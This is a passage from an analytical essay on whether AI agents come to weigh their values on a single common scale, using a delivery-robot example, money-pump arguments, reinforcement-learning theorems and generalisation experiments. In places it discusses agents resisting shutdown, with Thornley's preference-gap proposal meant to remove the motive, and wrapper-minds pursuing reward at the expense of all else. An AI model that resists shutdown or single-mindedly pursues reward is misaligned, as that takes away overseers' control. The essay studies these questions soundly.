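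Thornley concluded that an agent that looks ahead doesn't need the contract, and that an agent that doesn't look ahead will never notice what it has lost. The contract argument therefore works only when a far-sighted designer sets up a short-sighted agent, and the designer must also know which traps are more likely. Suppose the agent will choose once between A and B, and faces one of two equally likely traps. In the first, choosing B would have led to something better than A. In the second, choosing A would have led to something better than B. An agent that picks A with probability p follows a dominated strategy with probability p/2 + (1 − p)/2, which is one half whatever p is. If the first trap instead has a 60% chance, committing the agent to B lowers the figure to 40%, but only an agent that looks ahead can get it lower.

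Wentworth answered that even far-sighted agents rarely know which trades will come up. Thornley responded by treating uncertain prospects as options too. Suppose an agent that takes anchovy now has a 50% chance of later being offered pepperoni in exchange, and would accept the offer with probability p. Taking anchovy is then a gamble that gives pepperoni with probability p/2 and anchovy otherwise. The agent can compare that gamble with mushroom, and it will not knowingly choose a gamble it likes less than another.

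Gambles raise another difficulty. Theorists often represent incomplete preferences with several utility functions, and say that an agent prefers one gamble to another if its average utility is higher on every function. A coin toss between 10 parcels with no charge left and no parcels with 100 points left averages 5 parcels and 50 points, so on this approach the robot prefers the toss to a certain 4 parcels and 40 points. But it prefers neither possible result to the certain one. *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves more generally that preferences that are incomplete over a rich enough range of options can't satisfy both of two plausible principles. The first, the independence axiom, is that an agent that prefers X to Y also prefers a chance of X to the same chance of Y, other things being equal. The second is that an agent prefers a gamble to an alternative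 only if it prefers some possible result of the gamble to some possible result of the alternative.

Sami Petersen turned the case for memory and foresight into theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent compares whole plans instead of single trades. It keeps the plans that are acceptable by its present preferences, drops any that were worse than another of these when judged from an earlier point, and chooses freely among the rest. Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. The result holds for agents that reassess their plans at every step, if the chances of future events don't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. For agents that work backwards from the end, it holds without that restriction.

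The proposals differ in what they guarantee and what the agent needs:

| Rule | What it secures | Foresight | Memory | Knowledge of offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veto each trade separately | No loss from accepted trades | None | What the agent has now | The current offer |
| Randomised contract | A better mix of outcomes for every member | When signing, not when trading | The terms of the contract | Shared beliefs about how often each offer comes |
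| Never settle for less than a refused option | No ending worse than something refused | Predicting its own later choices | Everything it has refused | All offers in advance |
| Dynamic Strong Maximality | No sure loss and no missed sure gain | Whole plans | How plans compared earlier | Possible offers and their probabilities |

Petersen also considers agents that come across options they had never imagined. These agents may regret an earlier choice, but agents with complete preferences may too.

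Some philosophers object to letting the past matter in this way. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) defends each axiom of expected utility theory with a money pump, and he considers it irrational for preferences between the remaining options to depend on what has already happened. Thornley replies in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) that this kind of irrationality hardly matters for artificial agents. An agent can clearly make a plan and stick to it, and if engineers can train an artificial agent to do so, money pumps give it no reason to close the gaps in its preferences. Thornley wants to keep such gaps because an agent with no preference about when it shuts down should have no reason to resist shutdown.

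### Rankings without exchange rates

An agent can also rank every pair of plans and still refuse to give up any of one value for any amount of another. Skalse and Abate (2024) studied several aims of this kind in reinforcement learning in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. A scalar Markovian reward is a single number that depends only on the current situation and action. They proved that such a reward can replace several separate rewards, without changing how policies are ranked, only if that ranking matches the one given by a weighted sum of the separate rewards.

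A weighted sum can't always reproduce a strict priority ordering, which ranks policies by the first value and uses the second only to break ties. Suppose the robot puts unbroken glasses first and charge second, and an engineer tries to imitate this with a weighted sum in which one glass counts as much as 1,000 points of charge. A shortcut with a 1 in 2,000 chance of breaking a glass then counts as an expected loss of half a point. If the shortcut saves a whole point of charge, the weighted sum ranks it above a route with no risk, but the priority ordering ranks it below. Raising the weight on a glass to a million doesn't help, because the two rankings still disagree when the risk is below one in a million. And if charge has no weight at all, the sum can't separate two equally safe routes that use different amounts of charge.

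The disagreement depends on small probabilities. If the robot were certain of every result and its battery held 100 points, a weight of 101 points per glass would reproduce the priority ordering exactly.

Skalse and Abate also consider the aim of raising the worst-off objective. An agent with this aim judges each policy by its lowest score on any objective and prefers the policy whose lowest score is highest. Suppose one policy scores 10 for parcels and 0 for charge, another scores 0 and 10, and a third tosses a coin between them and averages 5 and 5. Their lowest scores are 0, 0 and 5, so the agent prefers the third. But under any weights, the third policy's total is the average of the other two totals, so no weighted sum ranks it above both. Skalse and Abate found exceptions for both aims only in degenerate cases, such as when one objective always has the lowest score, so the others never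 matter.

These results limit what a reward can express, but they don't show that an agent can do without a common scale. Raising the worst-off objective requires comparing a parcel score with a charge score, and the lower of the two is itself a single number for each policy. This rule can also permit waste, because it treats scores of 5 and 5 as no worse than 5 and 9. The theorem also concerns the order of all policies. If only the best policy matters, any policy that always takes the same action in the same situation is optimal under some ordinary reward. Skalse and Abate look at the whole order because training rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect ones correctly.

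### From separate choices to a single rate

Wentworth was not persuaded by Petersen's theorems. In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, he argued that once the agent has picked a plan, it behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen's essay compares such an agent to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but its choice of direction was arbitrary. In reply to Wentworth, Petersen added that an agent offered the same options again might choose differently.

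The delivery robot shows how both can be right. It is offered a harbour parcel for 8 points of charge and an old-town parcel for 3, and it can choose freely among the three policies that aren't dominated. Suppose it takes both parcels on Monday and neither on Tuesday, when the offers are the same. Neither day's choice is wasteful by itself, but over the two days the robot has delivered 2 parcels for 11 points. Taking only the old-town parcel each day would have delivered 2 for 6. So if parcels and charge add up across days, a robot that spends 8 points on one parcel on Monday can't refuse another for 3 on Tuesday without waste.

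The fungibility theorem implies that if an agent can randomise between policies and wastes nothing over a long run of choices, it will act over that run as if it had fixed weights. It may not have had those weights beforehand, and it might just as easily have followed a policy that fits different ones. Thornley and Petersen show that the agent doesn't need a complete ranking before it chooses, but its choices can still fit one afterwards.

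Gaps can last longer when the options fall into separate groups, with every pair ranked within a group and no pair ranked across groups. Petersen proves that, in cases without chance events, the agent can then always choose arbitrarily among at least as many options as there are groups, even if it keeps meeting options it hadn't imagined. Thornley's shutdown proposal can have this form, with one group for each length of time the agent might run. The robot's preferences don't have this form, because it can't rank 2 parcels with 30 points against 1 parcel with 50, but it prefers both to 1 parcel with 20. The first two options would have to be in different groups, and the third would have to be in both.

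Theory alone supports a common currency in the behavioural sense for agents that avoid all waste across choices whose goods add up. It doesn't support one in the internal sense, because an agent could behave the same way by keeping track of the options it has refused. It also doesn't show that an agent will avoid waste. A short-sighted agent that doesn't remember its refusals can't use any of these rules to correct itself, but training might correct it. Thornley allowed that gradient descent could make complete preferences hard to avoid, even though money-pump arguments do not.

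## Does training on diverse tasks force values onto one scale?

Training can correct waste that an agent never notices, as long as the waste lowers its score. Most training algorithms use gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges a network's weights in whatever direction reduces its loss. The loss is an average of how badly the network does across its training distribution, the range of situations it meets in training:

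L(θ) = Σ p(s) · ℓ(s, θ)

Here p(s) is how often situation s comes up, and ℓ(s, θ) is how badly a network with weights θ does in it. If the delivery robot never has to choose between a parcel and its battery during training, p(s) is zero for that conflict, so how the robot handles it doesn't affect the loss. Training on other situations may still change what the robot does there, because the network uses the same weights in every situation, but the change need not be an improvement.

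A thousand varied tasks therefore put no direct pressure on a conflict unless some of them contain it.

### How common must a conflict be?

A conflict in training may be too rare to affect what a network learns. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tested this with small maze games in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. In one game, a mouse earns reward for reaching cheese. When the cheese is in the top-left corner, a network that heads for the corner earns as much as one that heads for the cheese, so training on these mazes can't teach it which goal is rewarded. The researchers mixed in mazes with the cheese elsewhere, at shares from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, then tested the networks on mazes of that kind. With ordinary training, networks reliably went for the cheese only when it was away from the corner in about 10% of the training mazes. In a second game,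 where the cheese usually sat on a dish, separating the two in 1% of the mazes was enough.

The third game is closer to a trade-off. The mouse collects keys and uses up one to open each chest. Most training mazes have 3 keys and 10 chests, so every key is useful. The test mazes have 10 keys and 3 chests, so seven of the keys are useless. Networks wasted time on spare keys unless about 10% of their training mazes were like the test mazes. They behaved as if they had learned the value of a key when keys were scarce and still applied it when there were plenty.

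Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that this can happen whenever training is slightly imperfect. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and training stops once the average reward is within 0.01 of the best possible. If conflicts make up at most 1% of training, a network can get all of them wrong and still meet that standard.

### Two policies with the same training record

Suppose the robot's trainers now include some episodes in which parcels compete with charge and others in which charge competes with fragile goods, but none in which parcels compete with fragile goods. As before, the robot does best if it favours parcels over charge by a margin of 2 and charge over fragile goods by a margin of 1.

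One policy that fits this training gives each value a single strength: 3 for parcels, 1 for charge and 0 for fragile goods. The margin in any conflict is the difference between two strengths. Another policy keeps a table with a separate number for each pair of values, all starting at zero. Training changes the entry for parcels against charge to 2 and the entry for charge against fragile goods to 1. The entry for parcels against fragile goods stays at zero because nothing in training depends on it.

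The two policies have exactly the same loss, and more training on the same conflicts can't favor one over the other. But when parcels and fragile goods conflict for the first time, the first policy chooses by a margin of 3 and the second chooses at random.

A network can also combine the two methods. Suppose it computes each margin by adding a table entry to the difference between two strengths, and gradient descent adjusts strengths and entries from zero at the same speed. By the end of training, the margin of 2 consists of 9/8 from the strengths and 7/8 from the table, and the margin of 1 consists of 3/8 from the strengths and 5/8 from the table. Only the strengths carry over to the untrained pair, so its margin is 9/8 + 3/8 = 1.5.

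| Policy | Parcels over charge | Charge over fragile | Parcels over fragile (untrained) | Chance of favouring parcels over fragile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One strength per value | 2 | 1 | 3 | 95% |
| Strengths plus table | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 82% |
| Table of pairs | 2 | 1 | 0 | 50% |

The combined policy ranks the values sensibly but fails additive consistency, since 2 + 1 is not 1.5. If a network ends up with one scale, the loss on these two conflicts can't fully explain why. The network's architecture, its initial weights and the way the training algorithm selects among weights that fit equally well must explain the rest.

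Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, analyse a simplified neural network that learns comparisons in this way. Its behaviour depends on a "conjunctivity factor", α, which measures how far the network treats a pair of items as a unit of its own instead of as two separate items. At α = 0 the network can only rank, and at α = 1 it is a lookup table. If their model learns the robot's two trained margins exactly, its margin for the untrained pair is

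m = 3 · (1 − α) / (1 + α)

The combined policy has α = 1/3. Cheng and Lippl put α between 0 and 0.3 for typical networks with one hidden layer, and at about 0.15 for a common type. At α = 0.15, the untrained margin is 2.2 and the robot favours parcels about 90% of the time. A simple network can therefore come close to a single scale without training on the conflict in question.

It does so because, of all the weights that fit the training data, the learning method finds those with the smallest sum of squares. A strength helps fit every conflict that involves its value, while a table entry helps fit only one, so using strengths keeps the weights small. Lippl, Kay and colleagues had found the same tendency in networks whose internal features are fixed (*A mathematical theory of relational generalization in transitive inference*, 2024). They also found that networks that learn their own features,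 as most modern ones do, can generalise poorly on this kind of task.

### Forty-five rules or nine weights

The advantage of a single scale grows with the number of values. Ten values need nine relative weights instead of 45 pairwise rules, and 66 values need 65 instead of 2,145. Reducing the number of conflicts that training has to contain matters more than saving memory, since a large network has room for 2,145 numbers. A robot with one strength per value can learn from nine well-chosen conflicts how to settle the other 36, but a robot with a separate rule for each pair has to encounter all 45.

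The nine conflicts must link all ten values. Suppose five of the robot's values concern deliveries and five concern the safety of bystanders, and training never sets one group against the other. Training can then fix the relative strengths within each group, but not how the groups compare, because adding 10 to every safety strength would leave every trained margin unchanged. Even a robot with a perfect scale would use an arbitrary exchange rate the first time speed and safety conflicted.

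These counts assume that each value has the same strength in every situation, but charge should count for more when the battery is low. If each value's strength depends only on its own stakes, a scale reduces how many numbers the robot needs by even more. With ten values and five levels of stakes for each, the robot needs 49 relative weights if it uses a scale and 1,125 entries if it uses a table, one for each of the 25 combinations of stakes in each of the 45 pairs of values.

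The saving shrinks if the strengths also depend on the scene. A robot that weighs its values differently in 20 kinds of scene needs 20 sets of nine weights, and what it learns about conflicts in the harbour no longer helps it in the old town. If only two values conflict in each kind of scene, there is no saving, because the robot needs as many relative weights as pairwise rules, 20 in either case. Context-bound values are likely to produce such cases, since most are inactive most of the time.

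Weights that change with the scene can also preserve the waste that a scale is supposed to remove. The robot's margins add up within any one scene, but it may still be willing to use more charge on a parcel in the harbour than in the old town. To remove that waste, training has to reward the robot for the total across both places.

### Filling in the missing pairs

Psychologists have long studied a task much like the robot's. In transitive inference, a person or animal learns that A beats B, B beats C and so on, then has to choose between items it has never seen together. Several groups have recently given this task to transformers, the type of network behind language models.

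Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, trained small transformers on a ranking of seven images, using only neighbouring pairs. One network saw the same ranking throughout training, so it had to store the ranking in its weights. It ordered the untrained pairs correctly more often than chance, and did best on items far apart in the ranking. Inside the network, the main direction of variation tracked the distance between two items.

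A second network was given a new ranking in every example, with the neighbouring pairs and their answers listed in the input. It learned to find the matching pair in the list and copy the answer. This worked perfectly on neighbours, but on other pairs it did no better than chance unless one of the items was at the top or bottom of the ranking. The network could learn to infer the missing comparisons if its training included non-neighbouring pairs, or if it was first trained to fit linear equations, a task with no rankings. Both networks had learned their training comparisons, so success on those did not indicate how they would handle the missing ones.

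If a network places items on one scale, the margin between two items should grow with their distance, because it is the sum of the steps between them. *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons* (Singh, 2026) found this pattern in small transformers. Even when they answered perfectly, they were more confident about items further apart in the order and represented them further apart internally. In a larger pretrained language model, sizes and digits lay along a line but months formed a ring, so a network need not force everything it learns onto a line.

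Exceptions make the task harder. Cheng and Lippl studied rankings of nine items with a loop in the middle, where the fourth item beats the fifth, the fifth beats the sixth, and the sixth beats the fourth. No single scale fits the loop. Their simplified network can memorise it in the table part of its margins, but this also lowers the strengths of the items above the loop and raises the strengths of those below it. In some settings, the network wrongly ranks the seventh item over the third.

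Cheng and Lippl then fine-tuned four language models on rankings of sports teams and poker hands. When the rankings contained no exception, the models generally ordered the untrained pairs correctly. When the rankings contained one, the models still did better than chance on pairs whose items were both above the loop or both below it. But on pairs with one item on each side, some models did well and others were wrong more often than right. Penalising changes to the weights, which normally helps a network generalise, made this error worse.

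If a company gives its robot an overall order of priorities and then adds special cases, the robot might make similar errors when comparing values that the special cases never mention. The comparison is limited because poker hands have a true ranking, while there may be no true answer to how many minutes of delay a broken glass is worth. The training in these experiments also covers only which item wins, not by how much.

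### Reward estimates as a currency

Many reinforcement-learning methods already use a common scale during training. One part of the network, the critic, estimates the total reward still to come from a situation, V(s). The algorithm then compares what happened with what the critic expected:

A = r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next situation, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If A is positive, the result was better than expected, and the algorithm makes the action more likely. A replaces R in the simple policy-gradient rule.

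The critic can assign value even to things that earn no reward themselves, such as battery charge. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 10 for each parcel it delivers and −50 for each glass it breaks. If it can deliver one more parcel with 10% charge and three more with 30%, an accurate critic estimates about 20 more reward at 30% than at 10%. Each percentage point of charge is therefore worth about one unit of reward, on the same scale as parcels and glass.

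The policy, the part of the network that chooses actions, need not use those units. The critic's estimates change the policy during training, but the robot can then run without the critic. In conflicts that training contained, the policy may well trade off parcels against charge at the critic's rate. In other conflicts, its choices depend on how its weights happen to generalize. A robot that consults its reward estimates whenever it acts has a common currency in the internal sense. But its estimates for an untrained conflict are guesses from other cases, so the difference between strengths and a table also arises inside the critic.

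The units also depend on how people set the rewards. If the robot trained in three separate kinds of episode, and a perfect run in each earned a reward of 1, the critic would learn how well each kind of episode was going, but not how many intact glasses make up for one late parcel.

A single number per item can fail even on the ranking task. *Implicit Value Updating Explains Transitive Inference Performance* (Jensen, Muñoz and colleagues, 2015) notes that models that learn from errors in predicted reward routinely fail at transitive inference. Suppose a learner tries both items in each pair equally often. Choosing B is rewarded against C but not against A, so the estimated reward for B settles near one half. The same happens to every other item except the two at the ends. The learner has a common scale, but the scale measures how often choosing an item was rewarded, so the learner can't use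 it to rank B against D.

Jensen and colleagues' alternative, betasort, keeps an estimate of each item's position on a line. After every trial it adjusts all the positions, including those of items that weren't shown. That lets it infer the order of pairs it wasn't trained on, as monkeys and people do.

### The argument from unfamiliar situations

So far, varied training has mattered only because it contains particular conflicts. The essay *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, by the alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis, gives another reason that variety matters. A "wrapper-mind" is an agent whose general problem-solving ability serves one fixed goal. Ruthenis accepts that simple heuristics are faster and often work just as well, and that a collection of shards can approximate what earns reward well. But Ruthenis argues that if training is varied enough, any fixed collection will eventually fail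 to earn reward in some situation. Training would then favour an agent that can re-aim its heuristics at whatever the reward measures.

In the discussion of the essay, Ruthenis adds that an agent's memory is limited. If the environment is too varied for the agent to store a heuristic for every part of it, the agent has to invent new ones as it goes. Ruthenis expects training to direct the mechanism that invents them toward reward, and to let that mechanism overrule older heuristics that have stopped working.

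Suppose every training episode sends the robot to a new city, with different distances, parcels and charging points. No stored cutoff for charge per parcel works everywhere, so the robot has to work out a new one each time. To do that it needs a way to compare results, and if its reward counts both parcels and charge, the comparison has to weigh both. The pressure toward one scale is stronger here than in the argument about the number of rules, because memorising a city's cutoff doesn't help if that city never comes up again.

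Ruthenis goes much further, arguing that training pushes agents to pursue a single goal closely related to reward at the expense of everything else, because time spent on any other goal eventually reduces reward. But a robot with a common currency could still care separately about parcels, charge and glass, weigh them in the proportions that its training rewarded, and do equally well in every new city. Ruthenis also expects real training to fall short of the ideal, and perhaps to stop halfway, as evolution did with humans.

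Critics in the discussion thought the argument was close to circular. If "sufficiently diverse" means that only an agent aimed at reward can succeed, the conclusion follows from the definition and predicts little about any actual training run. One critic pointed out that if a collection of context-bound values does well in every training situation, gradient descent has nothing to correct. Another argued that agents with very different internal structures can behave identically in training but differently elsewhere, so anyone predicting an agent's structure has to explain why training would find that structure before another.

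The ability to invent heuristics also doesn't have to control the system's behavior. A context-bound heuristic could trigger it in an unfamiliar situation, and the system could store the results and carry on as before. Animals, for example, seek food, water, mates and safety, all of which helped their ancestors reproduce, but they don't have the goal of leaving as many descendants as possible. An animal that learned it could clone itself would not necessarily want to, though it may still weigh thirst against hunger.

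Varied tasks may still give an agent narrow experience, because the agent partly chooses its own training distribution. If the robot learns early on to recharge whenever its battery drops below 60%, it will rarely have to choose between delivering a parcel and recharging a nearly empty battery, even if it trains in extremely varied cities. As that conflict becomes less frequent, p(s) falls, and so does the pressure to settle it well. Turner makes a similar point about coherence, which benefits an agent most in situations it expects to meet. Training likewise improves an agent most in the situations where it spends its time.

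Trainers can help an agent learn the intended behaviour by searching for situations it handles badly and training on those more often. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested methods that do this by looking for mazes with high regret, where the network scores far below the best possible result. The strongest method could make small edits to mazes and used the best possible score for each one. It largely taught the intended behaviour in all three games at every share of conflict mazes above zero, even at 1 in 100,000.

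On the keys and chests task, the same method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best possible score from past attempts. High scores are hard to reach by chance when chests are rare, so the estimates were misleading. If the training distribution contains no conflict mazes, the method can succeed only if its edits can create some. Diversity can therefore put strong pressure on conflicts between values, but much depends on who or what chooses the situations and on whether the reward is correct in each one.

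### Training one trade-off and testing another

The most direct test would be to train an agent on some conflicts between its values, then measure the rates at which it trades those values against each other in other conflicts. Recent experiments come close to this.

*Multi-Objective Instruction-Aware Representation Learning in Procedural Content Generation RL* (2025) trains a network to build game levels that meet three goals at once. When the network was given instructions for only two of the goals, which had not happened in training, it made about as much progress as it had with all three, though somewhat less than networks trained on those two goals alone. Its task was easier than the robot's, because every pair of goals had already appeared together in its three-goal training.

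In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) trained language models to trade off the size of a payoff against its certainty. They wanted the models to act as if the value of x dollars were −e^(−0.01x). An agent with this utility function values an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $38, so it would take a certain $40 instead. But it would prefer a 75% chance of $600 to a certain $5. The function therefore determines how much expected money the model should give up for certainty, and that amount should stay the same however someone presents the choice.

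The researchers taught each model the rate by having it imitate a copy of itself whose instructions described a risk-averse character. The practice questions covered many kinds of decision but left out menus of options with numerical probabilities, which the researchers kept for testing. They trained other models directly on such menus, with small amounts of money at stake.

How well the rate carried over depended on the model. In Google's Gemma models, character training transferred strongly from money to hours of computing time, but more weakly to lives saved and to a user's money. In Alibaba's Qwen models, the best character-trained versions chose correctly 90% and 95% of the time when the researchers changed the form of the question, compared with 46% to 57% for the models trained on menus. In Gemma, the menu-trained models did as well as the character-trained ones or better. When the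 researchers removed the menu and asked the models to divide money freely, menu-trained models often answered in their old format and put everything on the gamble.

One character-trained Gemma model was too cautious on every question designed to test the exact rate. It had apparently learned, correctly, that it should avoid risk, but not how much weight to give a risk.

In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied values more like those in the robot example. They took 66 values from Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, and trained separate copies of four open models to follow one value each. They then tested the copies on 11,188 scenarios in which two values recommend different actions. They measured how much of the remaining gap to 100% training closes. If a model sides with a value in 60% of its conflicts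 before training and 80% after, training has closed half the gap.

Liu and colleagues found that training on one value tended to help the values that the model represented similarly, according to its internal activity when it followed or violated each of them. The correlation between that similarity and the effect of training was about 0.45 for the best methods, so similarity predicts only part of the effect. Similarity between written descriptions of the values had a correlation of just 0.05. This pattern is more complicated than we would expect if each value had its own independent strength. In that case, strengthening honesty would not change conflicts between other values, and their overall records would get slightly worse only because they would lose to honesty more often.

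These results count against the simplest version of the one-strength policy, but they don't rule out a common scale. Training might move several strengths together because the network uses overlapping features for related values. Liu and colleagues average each value's record over all its conflicts, so we can't tell from their figures whether the exchange rate between two given values stayed stable. Che and Wu come closer to testing this by predicting conflicts between pairs of values that their probes weren't trained on.

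Trainers could also reward consistency itself. In an experiment on beliefs, *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) penalises a small language model when its stated probabilities would let someone place a set of bets against it that is sure to win. After training, the model's incoherence score was almost zero for the negation word used in training. With a new negation word, the score rose to 0.0052, compared with 0.126 for a model trained without the penalty. A similar penalty on wasteful trades could make a model more consistent in conflicts that no trainer had listed, although this experiment tested only new wording for the same rule of probability.

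## When are local tie-breaking rules enough?

If conflicts between values are rare in training, a system may have little need for a single scale. Ngo argued in *Value systematization* that separate values leave the right answer to a conflict undefined, and one commenter asked why that would need fixing. People constantly follow whichever value feels stronger in the moment without thinking about it, and an AI system might do the same.

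This suggestion includes a common currency in the weak sense. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether exchange rates have to be stable, rather than whether an agent can compare its values at all.

### Adding up the strengths

The commenter who compared people with conflicting rules to agents that add up two utility functions argued that choosing the action with the highest sum settles every conflict, since exact ties almost never happen. Even a moral rule such as "killing is bad" fits this model. The rule makes some actions likely and others unlikely, and the logarithm of an action's probability can serve as its score:

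u(a) = log π(a) + constant

Ngo replied that this only moves the problem, because the scores depend on the exact probabilities. Situations where two rules clash make up a small part of what the probabilities describe, so slight changes in the probabilities can reverse the result.

Suppose the delivery robot does what its parcel value favours in 99.9% of parcel episodes, and what its charge value favours in 99.99% of charging episodes. Its trainers would hardly notice the difference. But the natural logarithms of the odds are 6.9 and 9.2, so when the two values conflict, the sum favours charge by 2.3, and the robot protects its battery about 91% of the time. A difference of less than a tenth of a percentage point, in episodes that contained no conflict, determines how the robot trades parcels against charge. A little more practice with parcels could reverse the result. Adding strengths does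 give the robot a definite choice, as the commenter said, but neither the trainers nor the reward selected it.

Adding strengths can also give a different result from following the strongest value. Suppose a steep cobbled street is the quickest way to a customer, but taking it uses extra charge and could break glasses. The parcel value counts for the street with a strength of 4, while the values for charge and fragile goods count against it with strengths of 2 and 3. The robot takes the street if it follows the strongest value, but not if it adds the strengths, because they total 5 against and 4 in favour.

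The same commenter pointed out that an agent that adds up its values can save effort without changing its behaviour. If one value never changes a decision, the agent can delete it. If the value sometimes does, the agent can replace it with a version that activates only when it is strong enough to change a decision. A robot whose charge value never changes a decision above 40% battery could ignore charge until the battery falls that low. Its charge value would then be context-bound, even though the robot would still trade charge against parcels at the same rates as in the original sum.

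### Exceptions, as in chess

A different reply to Ngo was that an agent can write exceptions into its rules. When two rules clash, it learns which one takes priority in that kind of situation, and as the exceptions build up, they change what the rules mean. The commenter who proposed this compared it to skill in chess, quoting the player Josh Waitzkin. A beginner learns a fixed value for each piece. An expert knows that a rook works better with a bishop than with a knight, but that a queen tends to work better with a knight, so no fixed values for bishops and knights fit both cases.

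Someone objected that chess has a correct overall standard, which is winning. The first commenter answered that learning works the same way whether the feedback is a lost game or a feeling of having chosen badly.

That may be true of the learning, but the objection is relevant to whether the exceptions will fit together. The result of a game tests a chess player's ideas about bishops and pawns on the same scale, so players tend to lose habits that give up a larger chance of winning in one part of the game for a smaller one in another. A bishop has no fixed value, but the player can still rank positions by the chance of winning. If one reward counted parcels, charge and broken glass in the same way everywhere, the robot's exceptions could become as well adjusted to each other as a chess expert's, even if nothing inside the robot represented value as a single quantity. If it learned them in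 separate yards with separate rewards, nothing would adjust them to each other.

### What four rules require

Following the strongest active value requires a current strength for each value, in units that allow comparison. Other local rules need less.

Suppose a robot has a fixed priority among its values, with protecting fragile goods first, keeping its battery charged second and delivering parcels third. Each value then only breaks ties left by those above it. The robot needs only this order and each value's ranking of the plans, so it never has to compare the values' strengths.

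With pairwise exceptions, the robot stores a winner for each pair of values, or for each pair in each kind of scene. This doesn't require comparing strengths either.

The robot could also check a list of cues in order and choose using the first one that separates its options. The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein proposed a rule like this in 1996, called "take the best", for guesses such as which of two cities has more people. The person guessing checks the most reliable cue first, perhaps whether either city is a capital, and stops as soon as a cue points to one of them. The robot might compare two routes by the risk of breakage, then by charge if the risks are about equal, then by delay.

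Cues are harder to order for preferences than for guesses, as the psychologists Lukasz Walasek and Gordon Brown (2023) explain in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*. For a guess about cities, the best order depends on how well each cue predicts population. A preference has no such target unless the agent already has an overall standard of value, so the order of its cues may depend on a hidden common scale. An agent without that standard must get its order some other way. A trained robot could get it from its trainers, who might try several orders and keep the one that suits the company best. The robot wouldn't need a common currency of its own, though the company would have one.

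| Rule | What it requires | Sense of common currency needed | Can choices run in a circle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest active value wins | A current strength for each value | Weak | Yes, if strengths change with the scene |
| Fixed priority | An order of values, and each value's ranking of the plans | None | No |
| Pairwise exceptions | A winner for each pair | None | Yes |
| First cue that discriminates | An order of cues, and how large a difference counts | None, though a scale may lie behind the order | Yes, if small differences count as ties |

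None of these rules needs a common currency in the behavioural or internal sense. Fixed priority looks the safest because it can't produce circular preferences. But almost any two routes differ slightly in the risk of breaking a glass, so a robot that puts avoiding breakage first will nearly always choose its route on that basis alone. The obvious fix is to ignore small differences, which turns the fixed priority into a list of cues with thresholds.

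### Running in circles

Thresholds bring circles back. Suppose the robot treats differences of less than 3 points of charge as ties and then picks the faster plan:

| Plan | Charge left | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 12 |
| B | 28 | 10 |
| C | 26 | 8 |

B beats A because both leave about the same charge and B is faster. C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because A leaves 4 more points of charge. Every plan therefore loses to another, even though each comparison is sensible.

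Pairwise exceptions can produce a cycle among the values. The robot might learn to favour parcels over charge, charge over fragile goods, and fragile goods over parcels. If each of these margins is 1, additive consistency fails, because the first two imply that parcels should beat fragile goods by 2, but parcels lose by 1. The best-fitting scores give all three values the same number, so a single scale explains none of the margins.

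On the robot's first working day, when all three values conflict, these rules produce no overall winner. If the robot settles one pair and then compares the winner with the remaining value, the remaining value always wins. If it compares parcels with charge first, parcels win but then lose to fragile goods. If it compares charge with fragile goods first, charge wins but then loses to parcels. The robot's route could therefore depend on which sensor reports last.

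A circle can also waste resources over several conflicts. The robot spends 12 points of charge to deliver an extra parcel. Later it accepts a broken glass to save 8 points, and then it gives up a parcel to protect a glass. If it had refused all three trades, it would have delivered the same number of parcels, broken the same number of glasses, and had 4 more points of charge.

Pairwise rules are unlikely to avoid circles by chance. Ten values form 120 groups of three. If a coin toss decided the winner of each pair, about 30 of those groups would form circles on average, and the chance of having none would be about one in ten million. Training isn't random like a coin toss, but if a system learns each exception separately, the winner of one pair doesn't constrain the winners of the others.

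### Arrow's theorem in a single mind

Walasek and Brown think that people lack a universal scale of value, and that this explains many inconsistencies in people's choices. They say people choose by "covering values", which make options comparable in a particular context. Suppose a university is choosing between two candidates for a job, and measures their research by h-index. One has an h-index of 62, meaning that 62 of their publications have at least 62 citations each, and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching rating of 7. If no higher standard covers both research and teaching, it makes no sense to ask whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching. The university can then use only the candidates' rankings on each value, and not the size of the differences between them.

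The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1950 how little anyone can do with rankings alone. He considered rules that combine several voters' rankings of three or more options into one complete ranking without circles. It seems reasonable to ask that such a rule should:

- work for any set of rankings the voters might have;
- put A above B if every voter does;
- decide between A and B only by how the voters rank those two;
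- not let one voter's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule does all of this. Walasek and Brown apply the theorem to one person, with values in place of voters.

They illustrate the problem using three apartments ranked on seven features. The first apartment ranks top on three features and the others on two each, so someone who counts first places will choose the first. But if the second apartment goes off the market, the third beats the first on four of the seven features, and the same person will switch to the third. Similarly, a robot that counted how many of its values ranked each plan first might change its route because a road it did not intend to use was closed.

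Walasek and Brown conclude that circular choices and reversals are inevitable for a mind that works with rankings alone. That claim goes further than Arrow's theorem, because a fixed priority among values uses only rankings and never produces circular choices. The theorem doesn't rule out a fixed priority because the top value always prevails, which violates the last of Arrow's conditions. Walasek and Brown describe that condition as giving every vote the same weight, but it rules out only a dictator. Having a dictator is a much weaker objection to a robot's way of choosing than to a voting system, since a robot's charge value has no right to be heard, as a citizen does.

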